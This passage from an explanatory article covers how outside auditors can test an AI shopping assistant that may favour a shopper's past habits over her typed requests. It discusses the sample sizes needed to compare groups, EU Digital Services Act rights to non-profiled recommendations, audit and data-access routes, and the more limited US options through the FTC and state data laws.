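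Comparing groups takes more data. With 50 cases from one group, the margin of error on a 67% rate is 13 points. The auditor would need roughly 1,400 people in each of two groups of real users to reliably detect a five-point difference between them. Most outside auditors can't recruit that many, so they depend on the data the store will share.

### What outside auditors can demand

The European Union gives outsiders more power than the United States does. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Amazon's store, must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. European data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their preferences. Using Ruth's old orders to predict what she wants would almost certainly count as profiling. Acting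 on the request she has just typed probably wouldn't, but it's less clear whether using a saved file of her aims would.

This right lets users turn off the influence of their habits, but it doesn't oblige the store to follow their requests. For Ruth, it might produce something like the request-only basket, including the oats. An auditor can also use it to send the same request with profiling on and off and see what the history changes. The Act was written with rankings and feeds in mind. It should cover an assistant that recommends products inside a large store, but it is less clear how it applies to an independent agent that shops across many sites.

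The Act gives outsiders some access to internal information as well:

- The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors the data they need. But these audits check whether the platform complies with the Act, which has no rule about conflicts between requests and habits.
- Researchers can apply through a national regulator for internal data to study systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection. They would have to argue that an assistant's treatment of its users' aims is such a risk.
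- All platforms that use recommender systems, apart from the smallest companies, must explain the main factors behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. An auditor can compare that explanation with what the assistant does.

EU consumer law also requires online marketplaces to disclose the main factors they use to rank search results, and bans paid placement in those results unless the seller clearly discloses it. Under data-protection law, any user can request a copy of their personal data and give it to an auditor. A few hundred volunteers could provide real shopping histories for testing, though they may not be typical shoppers.

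Shoppers in the United States have no general right to recommendations without profiling, and no federal consumer law entitles an independent auditor to a store's records. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a store advertises that its assistant follows customers' instructions and a paired test shows that it regularly doesn't, the auditor can send the evidence to the commission but can't force it to investigate.

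Some U.S. states give residents rights over their own data. Californians, for example, can ask many companies for the personal information they hold, including inferences about their preferences. Without these rights, an auditor would have to rely mostly on test accounts, which a store's terms may forbid, and on whatever the store agrees to provide.
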